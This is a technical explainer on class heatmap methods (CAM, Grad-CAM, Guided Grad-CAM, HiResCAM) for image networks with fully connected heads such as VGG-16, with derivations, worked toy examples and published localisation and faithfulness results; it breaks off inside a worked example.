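# Class heatmaps for image networks with fully connected layers: Grad-CAM and its variants

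## Why class activation mapping fails on networks with fully connected layers

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a method for showing which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for a class, such as "hen" or "dome". It produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers that software enlarges to the size of the image and lays over it in colour. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. CAM needs very little computation, but it works only on networks whose last layers have one particular form. VGG-16, a 2014 image network that researchers still use, does not have that form.

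Grad-CAM, published a year later, avoids this restriction by using gradients in place of the missing weights, and many variants followed. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) found 57 papers since 2016 that propose, refine or analyse such maps, searching only selected publishers and conferences.

### From pixels to class scores

VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel. Its first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of Stanford CS231n course notes, gives the example of a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours and so has 75 weights. The layer slides each filter over the image, and at each position multiplies the weights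 by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map or channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and the next layer's filters slide over all 64 at once.

A filter applies the same weights at every position, so its feature map records where in the image one pattern occurs. In early layers the patterns are edges and patches of colour, and in later layers they can be honeycomb or wheel-like textures. $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid.

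Two simpler operations come between the convolutions. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling usually divides each feature map into 2-by-2 squares and keeps only the largest number in each, which halves the map's width and height.

The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the part of the image that can affect the value at that position. It grows with depth, and pooling makes it grow faster. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, which introduced VGG-16, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) note that two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters cover 5 by 5 pixels and three cover 7 by 7. Calculated from their layer table, the receptive field at the last convolutional layer is 196 pixels wide, in an image only 224 pixels wide.

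The last feature maps of VGG-16 measure 14 by 14, so each heatmap cell, once enlarged, colours a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, even though the cell's value may depend on most of the image. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call the enlargement acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships, so what is at the top left of the image stays at the top left of the map. This convention is reasonable, but it does not guarantee that the coloured patch contained the evidence the network used.

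The head of the network is everything between the last convolutional layer and the class scores. The class score $y^c$ is the network's raw output for class $c$, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The methods here use the raw scores. Heads often contain fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input, and hence for every position of every channel. No filter slides across the input, so positions don't share weights.

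The gradient $g^k_{ij} = \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how fast the class score changes when one number in a feature map changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient is 0.5, adding 0.01 to $A^k_{ij}$ raises the score by about 0.005. For a large change, this estimate may be quite wrong. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the gradients for every channel and position in one backward pass.

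People want heatmaps to be faithful and to localise objects, and they often confuse the two. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) defines faithfulness as a visualisation's ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. Localisation is how well the bright region matches the object a person would point to, and researchers usually measure it against hand-drawn boxes or outlines. Draelos and Carin mention a model that predicted "horse" from a copyright watermark. A faithful heatmap for that model would highlight the watermark and score badly on localisation, while a heatmap that covered the horse would score well but hide the fault.

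### How CAM works

CAM depends on global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) had proposed it earlier, in *Network In Network*, to reduce overfitting. Fully connected layers have so many weights that they easily fit the training images but do worse on new ones, and taking a mean adds no weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 11.59% with a fully connected layer at the end, 10.88% when dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was added to that layer, and 10.41% with global average pooling instead. They also thought their design was easier to interpret, because each class had its own feature map, whose mean was the class score. They described the fully connected layers of ordinary networks as "a black box in between" the convolutions and the classes.

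Zhou and colleagues kept the pooling and dropped the requirement of one map per class. Their networks have any number of channels, take the mean of each, and pass the means to a single linear layer. That layer has one weight $w^c_k$ for each pair of class and channel, so the class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

This is a finite sum of products, and the order of addition makes no difference. Moving the sum over positions to the outside gives

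$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Each position has one number, and the average of those numbers is the class score.

A toy network with two channels of 2 by 2 makes this concrete. Suppose an image produces

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

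Both means are 1. If the class "dome" has the weights 3 and −1, its score is 3 − 1 = 2. If "palace" has the weights 1 and 2, its score is 3. The two maps are

$$M^{\text{dome}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{palace}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and they average to 2 and 3, as they should. The feature maps are the same for both classes and only the weights differ, yet the dome map is bright at the top left and negative along the bottom, where the palace map is bright. Zhou and colleagues show a real case much like this one: for a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

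Zhou and colleagues use a sum where Selvaraju and colleagues use a mean, so their formula omits the factor $1/Z$. This doesn't change the displayed map, because software rescales it. Zhou and colleagues also set the linear layer's bias, a constant added to each score, to zero. This doesn't change the map either, because a bias has no position in the image.

CAM involves no estimation in this derivation because the map is the class score itself, split into the contributions from each position before they are summed. In that sense it is faithful by construction. But this guarantee only covers the computation from the last feature maps onward. The map doesn't explain why the convolutions gave channel 2 high values along the bottom row.

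In such a network, raising any one number in channel $k$ by a small amount raises the channel's mean by $1/Z$ of that amount, so the gradient is $g^k_{ij} = w^c_k / Z$ at every position and for every image. The gradients therefore give the same information as the last layer's weights.

### The head of VGG-16

VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, five max-pooling steps and three fully connected layers. Its head begins after the last convolutional layer, which outputs 14 by 14 feature maps. The parameter counts below exclude biases and use the layer sizes from Stanford CS231n.

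| Stage | Numbers that come out | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer, with ReLU | 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 | 2,359,296 |
| Max pooling | 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 | 0 |
| First fully connected layer, with ReLU | 4,096 | 102,760,448 |
| Second fully connected layer, with ReLU | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Third fully connected layer | 1,000 class scores | 4,096,000 |

The three fully connected layers hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights, and the first alone holds nearly 103 million.

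A CAM heatmap for "hen" requires one weight for each of the 512 channels in these feature maps, but VGG-16 has no such weights. After max pooling, each channel has 49 values, and the network flattens all 512 channels into a list of 25,088. Each value has a separate weight to each of the 4,096 hidden units in the next layer. A single channel therefore has about 200,000 weights, and none is specific to any one class because every class score depends on the same hidden units. The only weights specific to "hen" are the 4,096 in the last layer, which apply to hidden units that have no position in the image.

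Without the ReLUs, the three fully connected layers could be multiplied together to get weights from the feature maps to the classes, because three linear layers in a row amount to one linear layer. VGG-16 would then have 49 weights per channel for each class, one for each position. That is too many for CAM, which uses one, but the class score would still be a sum over positions of the pooled maps.

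The ReLUs in the fully connected layers prevent the class score from being written as a sum of separate contributions from each position. For example, suppose a hidden unit computes $h = \max(0, a + b - 3)$, where $a$ comes from the top left of the image and $b$ from the bottom right. If both equal 2, the unit outputs 1. Setting either one to zero reduces the output to 0, so each corner seems to account for the whole output. Crediting each with the full output gives a total of 2, twice the actual output. Any division between the corners therefore needs a rule from outside the network. CAM's derivation needs no such rule because each position adds its part to the score regardless of what the other positions contain.

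Max pooling adds a smaller complication of the same kind. It keeps only the largest of the four numbers in each 2 by 2 square, and the position of that number changes from image to image.

A fully connected layer is equivalent to a convolution with a filter as large as its input, but converting it to one only shows how the class score varies between crops of an image, not which parts of a crop produced its score. Simonyan and Zisserman made this conversion at test time, turning the first fully connected layer into a convolution with 7 by 7 filters and the other two into convolutions with 1 by 1 filters. They ran the converted network on images larger than 224 pixels, which gave a grid of scores for each class, and then averaged the scores. For a 384 by 384 image, the grid is 6 by 6, according to Stanford CS231n. Each of its 36 cells holds the score for a complete 224 by 224 crop, and the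 crops are 32 pixels apart. An image of the normal size contains only one such crop, so the grid has a single cell.

### The rebuilt networks of 2015

Zhou and colleagues dealt with the problem by changing the networks. In VGGnet (their name for the VGG network), they replaced everything after the last convolutional layer, including the final max pooling, with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 3-by-3 filters, followed by global average pooling and then a single linear layer with softmax. They did the same to GoogLeNet and to AlexNet, an older network from 2012 that also has fully connected layers. They then trained the rebuilt networks further on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report that training from scratch gave similar results.

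The table shows how this affected classification on the ImageNet validation images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
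| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet with two more convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as 1–2% in most cases. That fits the top-5 figures for VGGnet and GoogLeNet better than the top-1 figures, where every rebuilt network lost more than two points. AlexNet lost 8.5 points and recovered most of them only when Zhou and colleagues added two convolutional layers before the pooling. AlexNet's fully connected layers plausibly did work that its five convolutional layers could not take over. VGGnet, which has many more convolutional layers, had 2.2 points more error. That is a small loss given that the new head has fewer than 6 million weights and the old one had about 124 million. Still, performance did drop, contrary to the remark in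 Stanford CS231n that VGGnet's fully connected layers can be removed without any loss.

Some of the accuracy loss comes from changes other than removing fully connected layers. GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling, but Zhou and colleagues removed layers from it to get feature maps of 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7, because finer maps locate objects better. It still lost 3.1 points of accuracy. VGGnet's loss may also have several causes, since they removed a pooling step and added a convolution as well as replacing the head.

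The increase in error from rebuilding the network also depends on which baseline is used. Zhou and colleagues report a top-1 error of 31.2% and a top-5 error of 11.4% for the unmodified VGG-16, while Selvaraju and colleagues, who tested a ready-made copy, report 30.38% and 10.89%. Both papers give a top-1 error of 33.4% for the rebuilt network, so rebuilding raised top-1 error by 2.2 points from the first baseline and 3.0 points from the second. Neither paper explains why the baselines differ, but a different copy of the network or a different way of cropping the test images could be the reason. The two baselines should not be treated as the same measurement.

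Arguably a more serious objection than accuracy is that the rebuilt network is a different one, with new layers and retrained weights. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a VGG-16 already in use classified a particular cat as a dog. The map from the rebuilt version shows how that version arrived at its scores, and that version may not have made the same mistake. This hardly matters to someone who can choose the network before training, but it defeats the purpose for someone who needs to examine a finished network. Retraining also requires the training images and computing time.

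Some people in the first position still use this remedy. *Soft-CAM* (2025), a method for medical images, replaces the heads of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with layers of 1 by 1 convolutions that directly produce an evidence map for each class. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025), which deals with microscope slides cut into many tiles, cites the ability to use CAM as the main reason for ending its networks in global average pooling.

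### Which networks still have such heads

Most well-known image networks after VGG need no rebuilding for CAM. The residual networks (ResNets) in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) end with global average pooling and one layer that computes the 1,000 class scores. That layer is called "fully connected", but it meets CAM's requirement of exactly one weight per channel and class because its inputs are the channel means. The DenseNets in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) end the same way. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) also lists ResNeXt, EfficientNet, MobileNet and the Swin Transformer as networks with global average pooling near the classifier, and treats VGG-16 as the exception.

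The version of VGG-16 in that comparison contains an "adaptive average pooling" layer, but this layer outputs a 7 by 7 map for each channel rather than a single mean. With an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the max-pooled maps are already 7 by 7, so the layer leaves them unchanged and all 25,088 values go on to the fully connected layers.

Most networks with large fully connected heads are older designs, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They are no longer among the best classifiers, but researchers still use VGG-16 to test heatmaps. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) evaluates a new method on VGG-16, ResNet50 and MobileNet, and *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) uses VGG-16 as its example of a classical deep network, alongside ResNet50 and the more modern ConvNeXt. VGG-16 is also still adequate for smaller tasks. In *Fusion-CAM*'s tests on the VOC 2007 photographs,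 it reached 96.13% accuracy, while ResNet50 reached 96.64% with less than a fifth as many weights.

Newer networks can also have this problem after being adapted to a new task, because people routinely keep the convolutional layers and replace the head. *Evaluation of Big Data based CNN Models in Classification of Skin Lesions* (2020) did this with DenseNets. In its original form, the smallest of them averages each of its 1,024 feature maps, which are 7 by 7, into a single number. The adapted version takes smaller images and sorts them into seven classes of skin lesion. Its feature maps are 2 by 2, and it flattens them into 4,096 numbers that connect directly to the seven class scores. Because there is no hidden layer in between, each score is still a sum over positions, but each channel now has four weights per class, one for each position, and CAM has no rule for combining them into one.

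## Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16

Grad-CAM computes a single weight for each channel for a given class, even in a network that contains no such weight. It averages the gradients of the class score over every position in the channel. The method requires no added layers or retraining, so the heatmap describes the same network that made the prediction.

### The steps and the array sizes

For VGG-16 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure of Selvaraju and colleagues runs as follows.

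1. Run the image through the network. Store the feature maps that leave the last convolutional layer after its ReLU (512 channels of 14 by 14, or 100,352 numbers), and carry on through the head to the 1,000 class scores.
2. Choose a class $c$ and take its raw score $y^c$. It need not be the class with the highest score.
3. Backpropagate from that score to the stored feature maps. The backward pass starts from a list of 1,000 numbers, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others, and ends with one gradient for each stored number, so the result is again 14 by 14 by 512.
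4. Average the 196 gradients of each channel. This gives 512 channel weights.
5. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the 512 products at each position. This gives one grid of 14 by 14.
6. Replace the negative numbers in the grid with zero.
7. Divide by the largest number, so that the values run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values smoothly.

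In symbols, steps 4 to 6 are

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big),$$

where $\alpha^c_k$ is the channel weight, $L^c$ is the heatmap and $Z$ is 196.

Most of the gradients in step 3 are zero because the head of VGG-16 begins with max pooling. A small change to a number that is not the largest in its 2 by 2 square has no effect on the score, so at most 49 of a channel's 196 gradients differ from zero. The average still divides by 196, but this scales all channel weights equally and does not change the finished heatmap.

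The backward pass takes little compute because it stops at the last convolutional layer. Based on the layer sizes, it needs about 120 million multiplications, compared with about 15 billion for the forward pass through the thirteen convolutional layers. Occlusion, an older method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes, needs a complete forward pass for every patch position.

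### The reasons for the choices

Selvaraju and colleagues specify the score before softmax without arguing for it, but there is a good reason. If $p^c$ is the probability that softmax assigns to class $c$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p^c\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_d p^d\,\frac{\partial y^d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),$$

where $d$ runs over all classes. The second term mixes in the other classes. A patch that only lowered the score for "dog" would raise the probability of "cat", and could appear in the heatmap for "cat" without having contributed anything to that class's score. And when the network is nearly certain of "cat", the two terms in the bracket almost cancel and leave hardly any gradient to work with.

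The last convolutional layer is a compromise between meaning and position. Its channels respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, than the channels of earlier layers do, and it keeps a spatial grid, which the fully connected layers after it lack. When Selvaraju and colleagues made "tiger cat" heatmaps from successively earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps covered the cat less and less well. They judged the maps by eye against the cat's position, so the result is evidence about localisation. Heatmaps from earlier layers can also be expected to be less faithful, because more ReLUs lie between those layers and the class score, which makes gradients a less accurate description of that part of the network.

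This choice loses detail. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a hand-sign classifier whose last grid is also 14 by 14. The paper reports that the heatmaps find the right region of the hand but cannot separate the fingers, and that maps from the previous stage are sharper.

Averaging reduces each channel's gradients to the single number that CAM's formula requires. To test this and other choices, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each heatmap and compared it with hand-drawn boxes on ImageNet. The standard method had a top-1 localisation error of 59.65%, about the same as the 59.96% from taking each channel's largest gradient instead. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%. They still kept the signs because the absolute-value heatmaps looked worse,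 and because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a heatmap that also covers other objects.

The final ReLU removes positions where the weighted sum is negative. Selvaraju and colleagues want only the features that support the class, and they expect negative positions to belong to other objects. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error to 74.98%. The size of this increase is odd, because the boxes enclose cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and that threshold excludes negative cells with or without a ReLU. Much of the increase probably comes from rescaling. If software sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, a cell with a value of 0 in a map that runs from −12 to 12 ends up at 0.5, far above the threshold.

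A drawback of the ReLU is that regions that lowered the score and regions that had no effect both come out as zero, so a reader can't tell them apart in the heatmap.

### Why Grad-CAM gives CAM's map where CAM works

On a network that meets CAM's condition, every gradient in channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$, so their average is the same number:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{w^c_k}{Z} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

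The weighted sum of the feature maps is then

$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}M^c_{ij},$$

which is CAM's map divided by $Z$. Dividing each map by its own maximum removes the factor. The ReLU does not interfere, because multiplying by a positive number never changes which values are negative. Apart from the ReLU, which CAM does not have, the two methods therefore draw the same picture.

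The toy network with the classes "dome" and "palace" shows this in numbers. Its feature maps have four positions, and the weights for "dome" are 3 and −1, so the gradients are 0.75 throughout the first channel and −0.25 throughout the second. The weighted sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

a quarter of CAM's map at every position. After the ReLU and the division by the maximum, only the top left cell remains, with the value 1. CAM's map gives exactly the same result after those two operations.

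For GoogLeNet, which ends in average pooling in its original form, Selvaraju and colleagues report a top-1 localisation error of 60.09% and a top-5 error of 49.34% with both CAM and Grad-CAM. This agrees with the proof, but it may not be an independent check, because the figures are identical to those that Zhou and colleagues had published for CAM, using boxes drawn at 20% of the maximum instead of 15%. Two different thresholds would be unlikely to give the same errors to the second decimal, so Selvaraju and colleagues probably either used the older threshold for this network or reused the older figures.

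### The channel weight as a partial linearisation

In VGG-16 the gradients vary by position and by image. Selvaraju and colleagues call the channel weight a "partial linearization" of the network downstream of the feature maps. Linearising a function means approximating it near one point with a straight line.

For one particular image, each hidden unit in the fully connected layers either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and each max-pooling square has one largest number. With these states held fixed, nothing nonlinear remains in the head. Write $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the weights of the first two fully connected layers and $w_c$ for the 4,096 weights of class $c$ in the third. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one, and let $P$ pick out the largest number in each pooling square. The gradients, laid out as one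 long row, are then

$$g = w_c^{\top} D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 P.$$

Backpropagation multiplies these matrices from left to right. The product contains one weight for every position of every channel, and for this image the class score is exactly

$$y^c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b,$$

where $b$ collects the contributions of the biases. A different image activates different hidden units, which changes $D_1$ and $D_2$ and so gives different weights. CAM can read its weights from the last layer once and reuse them for every image, while Grad-CAM must compute them again each time.

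The earlier hidden unit, $h = \max(0, a + b - 3)$, shows the limits of this approximation. Its gradient is 1 for each input when both inputs are 2, but the output and both gradients are zero when both inputs are 1. Raising $a$ from 1 to 2.5, with $b$ still at 1, would raise the output to 0.5, which the zero gradients don't predict. Gradients are accurate for changes too small to switch a unit on or off, but readers are tempted to use a heatmap to draw conclusions about a much larger change, removing whatever is in the bright region.

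Selvaraju and colleagues do not explain why they call the linearisation "partial". One reason could be that it covers only the head, not the convolutional layers. Grad-CAM also discards most of the linearisation by averaging 100,352 gradients into 512 channel weights. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to every number in channel $k$ changes the score by $Z\varepsilon\alpha^c_k$, so the weight $\alpha^c_k$ measures the effect of raising the whole channel evenly. Real feature maps are uneven, however, and multiplying them by an average gradient can assign credit to the wrong locations.

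*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) classifies Grad-CAM as a "gradient-based proxy" for a convolutional network's decision mechanism, rather than a direct readout. This description is fair for VGG-16 but too harsh for a ResNet, where Grad-CAM at the last layer gives the same map as CAM.

One would then expect VGG-16's heatmaps to be less faithful, and some recent evidence suggests they are. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* applied Grad-CAM and another method, CRAFT, to 90 trained states of three networks, and found the explanations for VGG16 less faithful than those for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. The three networks differ in much more than their heads, so this result doesn't show that the heads are the cause.

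### Guided Grad-CAM and negated gradients

A 14 by 14 heatmap can show that the cat mattered, but it is too coarse to show whether the cat's stripes did. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail from guided backpropagation, an earlier method that carries gradients back to the pixels. At each ReLU, it keeps a gradient only if the gradient is positive and the unit was active. The result has the full resolution of the image and shows edges and textures clearly, but it looks almost the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to 224 by 224 and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation result.

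For "tiger cat", the product shows stripes, ears and eyes on the cat and nothing on the dog beside it. Crowd workers could tell which of two classes a picture was meant to show more often with the product than with guided backpropagation alone. Everything that depends on the class comes from Grad-CAM, at a resolution of 14 by 14. The fine lines come from guided backpropagation and would be much the same for "dog", so the visible stripes are weak evidence that stripes raised the score for "tiger cat".

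Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a "counterfactual" version, which reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging. It highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident of the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" covers the dog. Reversing the gradients flips the sign of the weighted sum, so the ReLU keeps the values it previously removed. The standard and counterfactual maps are the positive and negative parts of the same grid. In the toy network, the counterfactual map for "dome" covers the bottom row. Despite its name, the method doesn't remove anything from the image, and it predicts the effect of removal using the same linearisation as the standard map.

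The channel weights can also explain a prediction without a heatmap. In the 2019 version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used a technique by Bau and colleagues to label each channel of a VGG-16 that classifies places with the concept it responds to. For a bookshop, the channels with the highest weights included "book" and "shelf", and those with the lowest included "sky", "road" and "car". The low-weight channels barely affect a heatmap, because a channel such as "sky" is near zero where there is no sky, and so is its product with any weight.

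### Captions and questions about images

Step 2 works with any number that the network computes from the feature maps by differentiable operations, so Grad-CAM is not limited to classifiers.

For captions, Selvaraju and colleagues used neuraltalk2, a program in which VGG-16 processes the image and a recurrent network generates a sentence one word at a time. They replaced the class score with the logarithm of the probability of the whole caption. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the heatmap covered both but not a nearby woman whom the caption did not mention.

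They later measured this with captions another program had written for individual boxes in an image. They gave each caption to neuraltalk2 and divided the heatmap's average brightness inside the box by its average brightness outside. A uniform map would have a ratio of 1. Grad-CAM reached 3.27, guided backpropagation 2.32 and Guided Grad-CAM 6.38. The result was poorer for single words. With a different caption network, the brightest point of a word's heatmap fell on a matching object in only 30.0% of cases, over 1,000 images.

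Visual question answering fits the classification scheme more directly. The network receives an image and a question and chooses among 1,000 possible answers, each with its own score. In the network that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, the image and the question meet only after the convolutional layers, where the network multiplies a list of numbers from the image by a list from the question. The feature maps are therefore identical for every question about an image, and only the gradients change. In a striking but selected example from their paper, the question was about the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The heatmap highlighted the lower part for "red", the cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

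### Boxes on ImageNet

The main quantitative test in 2016 and 2017 was ImageNet's localisation task. A network must name the class and draw a box around the object. The area shared by this box and the hand-drawn one must be at least half of their combined area. An image counts as an error if either the class or the box is wrong. The networks were trained without boxes.

The last column of this table, calculated from the published errors, gives the share of images with a correct box among those whose top-scoring class was correct.

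| Method and network | Top-1 classification error | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Correct box, given the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% | 62.5% |
| CAM, rebuilt VGGnet | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% | 64.3% |
| Grad-CAM, original AlexNet | 44.2% | 68.3% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| CAM, rebuilt AlexNet | 51.1% | 67.19% | 52.16% | 67.1% |

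On VGG-16, Grad-CAM beats CAM by 0.69 points on the top-1 measure but trails it by 1.27 points on the top-5 measure. It leads on top-1 only because the original network classifies more images correctly, which more than makes up for its slightly worse boxes. For AlexNet, Selvaraju and colleagues compare Grad-CAM only with another method for unmodified networks. The CAM figures that Zhou and colleagues had already published are better than Grad-CAM's on both measures, even though the AlexNet rebuilt for CAM classifies much less accurately than the original.

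CAM's better boxes may come from the retraining, so they don't show that CAM is the better method when the networks differ. Zhou and colleagues argue that training with average pooling encourages a network to respond to the full extent of an object, since every inactive position lowers the mean. Replacing average pooling with max pooling raised the top-1 localisation error of their rebuilt GoogLeNet from 56.40% to 57.78%.

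Grad-CAM did clearly better than other methods that do not modify VGG-16. Boxes from plain pixel gradients had a top-1 error of 61.12%, and those from c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability) had an error of 70.92%. c-MWP, a 2016 method by Zhang and colleagues, traces a class back through the network as a chain of probabilities.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used heatmaps as rough starting points for training a network to outline objects. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by their combined area, was 49.6% with Grad-CAM maps and 44.6% with CAM maps. Two of the failures they show are typical of coarse heatmaps. One set of outlines included two people's faces but not their clothes, and another missed the thin frames of bicycles.

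### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues had also devised the pointing game, which tests only whether the brightest point of a heatmap lies on an object of the right class. In a harder version, Selvaraju and colleagues computed heatmaps for the network's five highest-scoring classes, some of which were absent from the image. Each method could reject a class if the class's heatmap stayed below a threshold, and rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP scored 60.30%.

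The ten-point lead is substantial, but it reflects both how well a method locates objects that are present and how well it avoids highlighting anything for absent ones. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that c-MWP highlights arbitrary regions for absent classes, so the rejection rule probably accounts for some of the lead.

The result's implications for fully connected heads are also in some doubt, because a footnote in the paper names the network as a GoogLeNet, while the appendix of the 2019 version attributes the same scores to VGG-16. If it was a GoogLeNet with its usual ending, Grad-CAM's maps were the same as CAM's.

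### Agreement with occlusion and with people

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing heatmaps with occlusion maps, which they chose because these don't depend on gradients. For each image, they ranked positions by heatmap brightness and by how much the score fell when a mask covered them, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation. The averages over 2,510 PASCAL photographs were 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

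The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The ranking of the correlations supports this, but all of them are weak. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, a rank correlation of 0.254 means that a heatmap and an occlusion map agree on which of two random positions matters more about 59% of the time, compared with about 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for guessing. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as a bright blob in the centre of every image. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the blob might have done quite well.

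Occlusion can also misrepresent what a network uses. If two regions each suffice for a class, covering one of them barely changes the score, although the network used both. A low correlation with an occlusion map can therefore reflect faults in either map.

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen with the mouse only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with these human maps, for 1,374 pairs of question and image, and found a rank correlation of 0.136. They call the network "surprisingly good" at finding the relevant regions, considering that it was not trained to do so. That claim is hard to accept given the other figures for the same pairs, all from Das and colleagues.

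| Map compared with the human maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 0.136 |
| Networks with a built-in attention map | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.458 |
| Prediction of where people look without any question | 0.497 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 |

A central blob that ignores both the image and the question does more than three times as well as Grad-CAM, partly because people tend to ask about things in the middle of photographs. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the blob, the prediction of where people look fell to −0.063 and the best attention network to 0.114. Selvaraju and colleagues report no figure for Grad-CAM on this reduced set, where the comparison would have been fairer.

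The low agreement with people could come from the heatmaps or from the network itself. Selvaraju and colleagues later reported a rank correlation of 0.60 between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps for question answering, against 0.42 for guided backpropagation. They don't explain why 0.60 is so much higher than the 0.254 for classification. If the 0.60 figure holds, the heatmaps follow this network fairly well, and the network mostly relies on different parts of the image than people do. In one of their examples that fits this reading, a version of the network built on AlexNet answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, but its heatmap did not cover the ball.

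## A network with one fully connected layer: Grad-CAM compared with HiResCAM

The simplest head that CAM doesn't work with is a single fully connected layer that takes the feature maps without pooling, as in the skin-lesion DenseNet. The gradients of a class score with respect to the feature maps are exactly this layer's weights for that class, so any error in a Grad-CAM heatmap at this layer must come from averaging the gradients.

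### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has one channel of 2 by 2, and the fully connected layer has one weight per position for the chosen class:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a bias of zero, the score is 3·2 + 1·0 + 0·0 + 2·(−1) = 4. Writing the four products in their places gives

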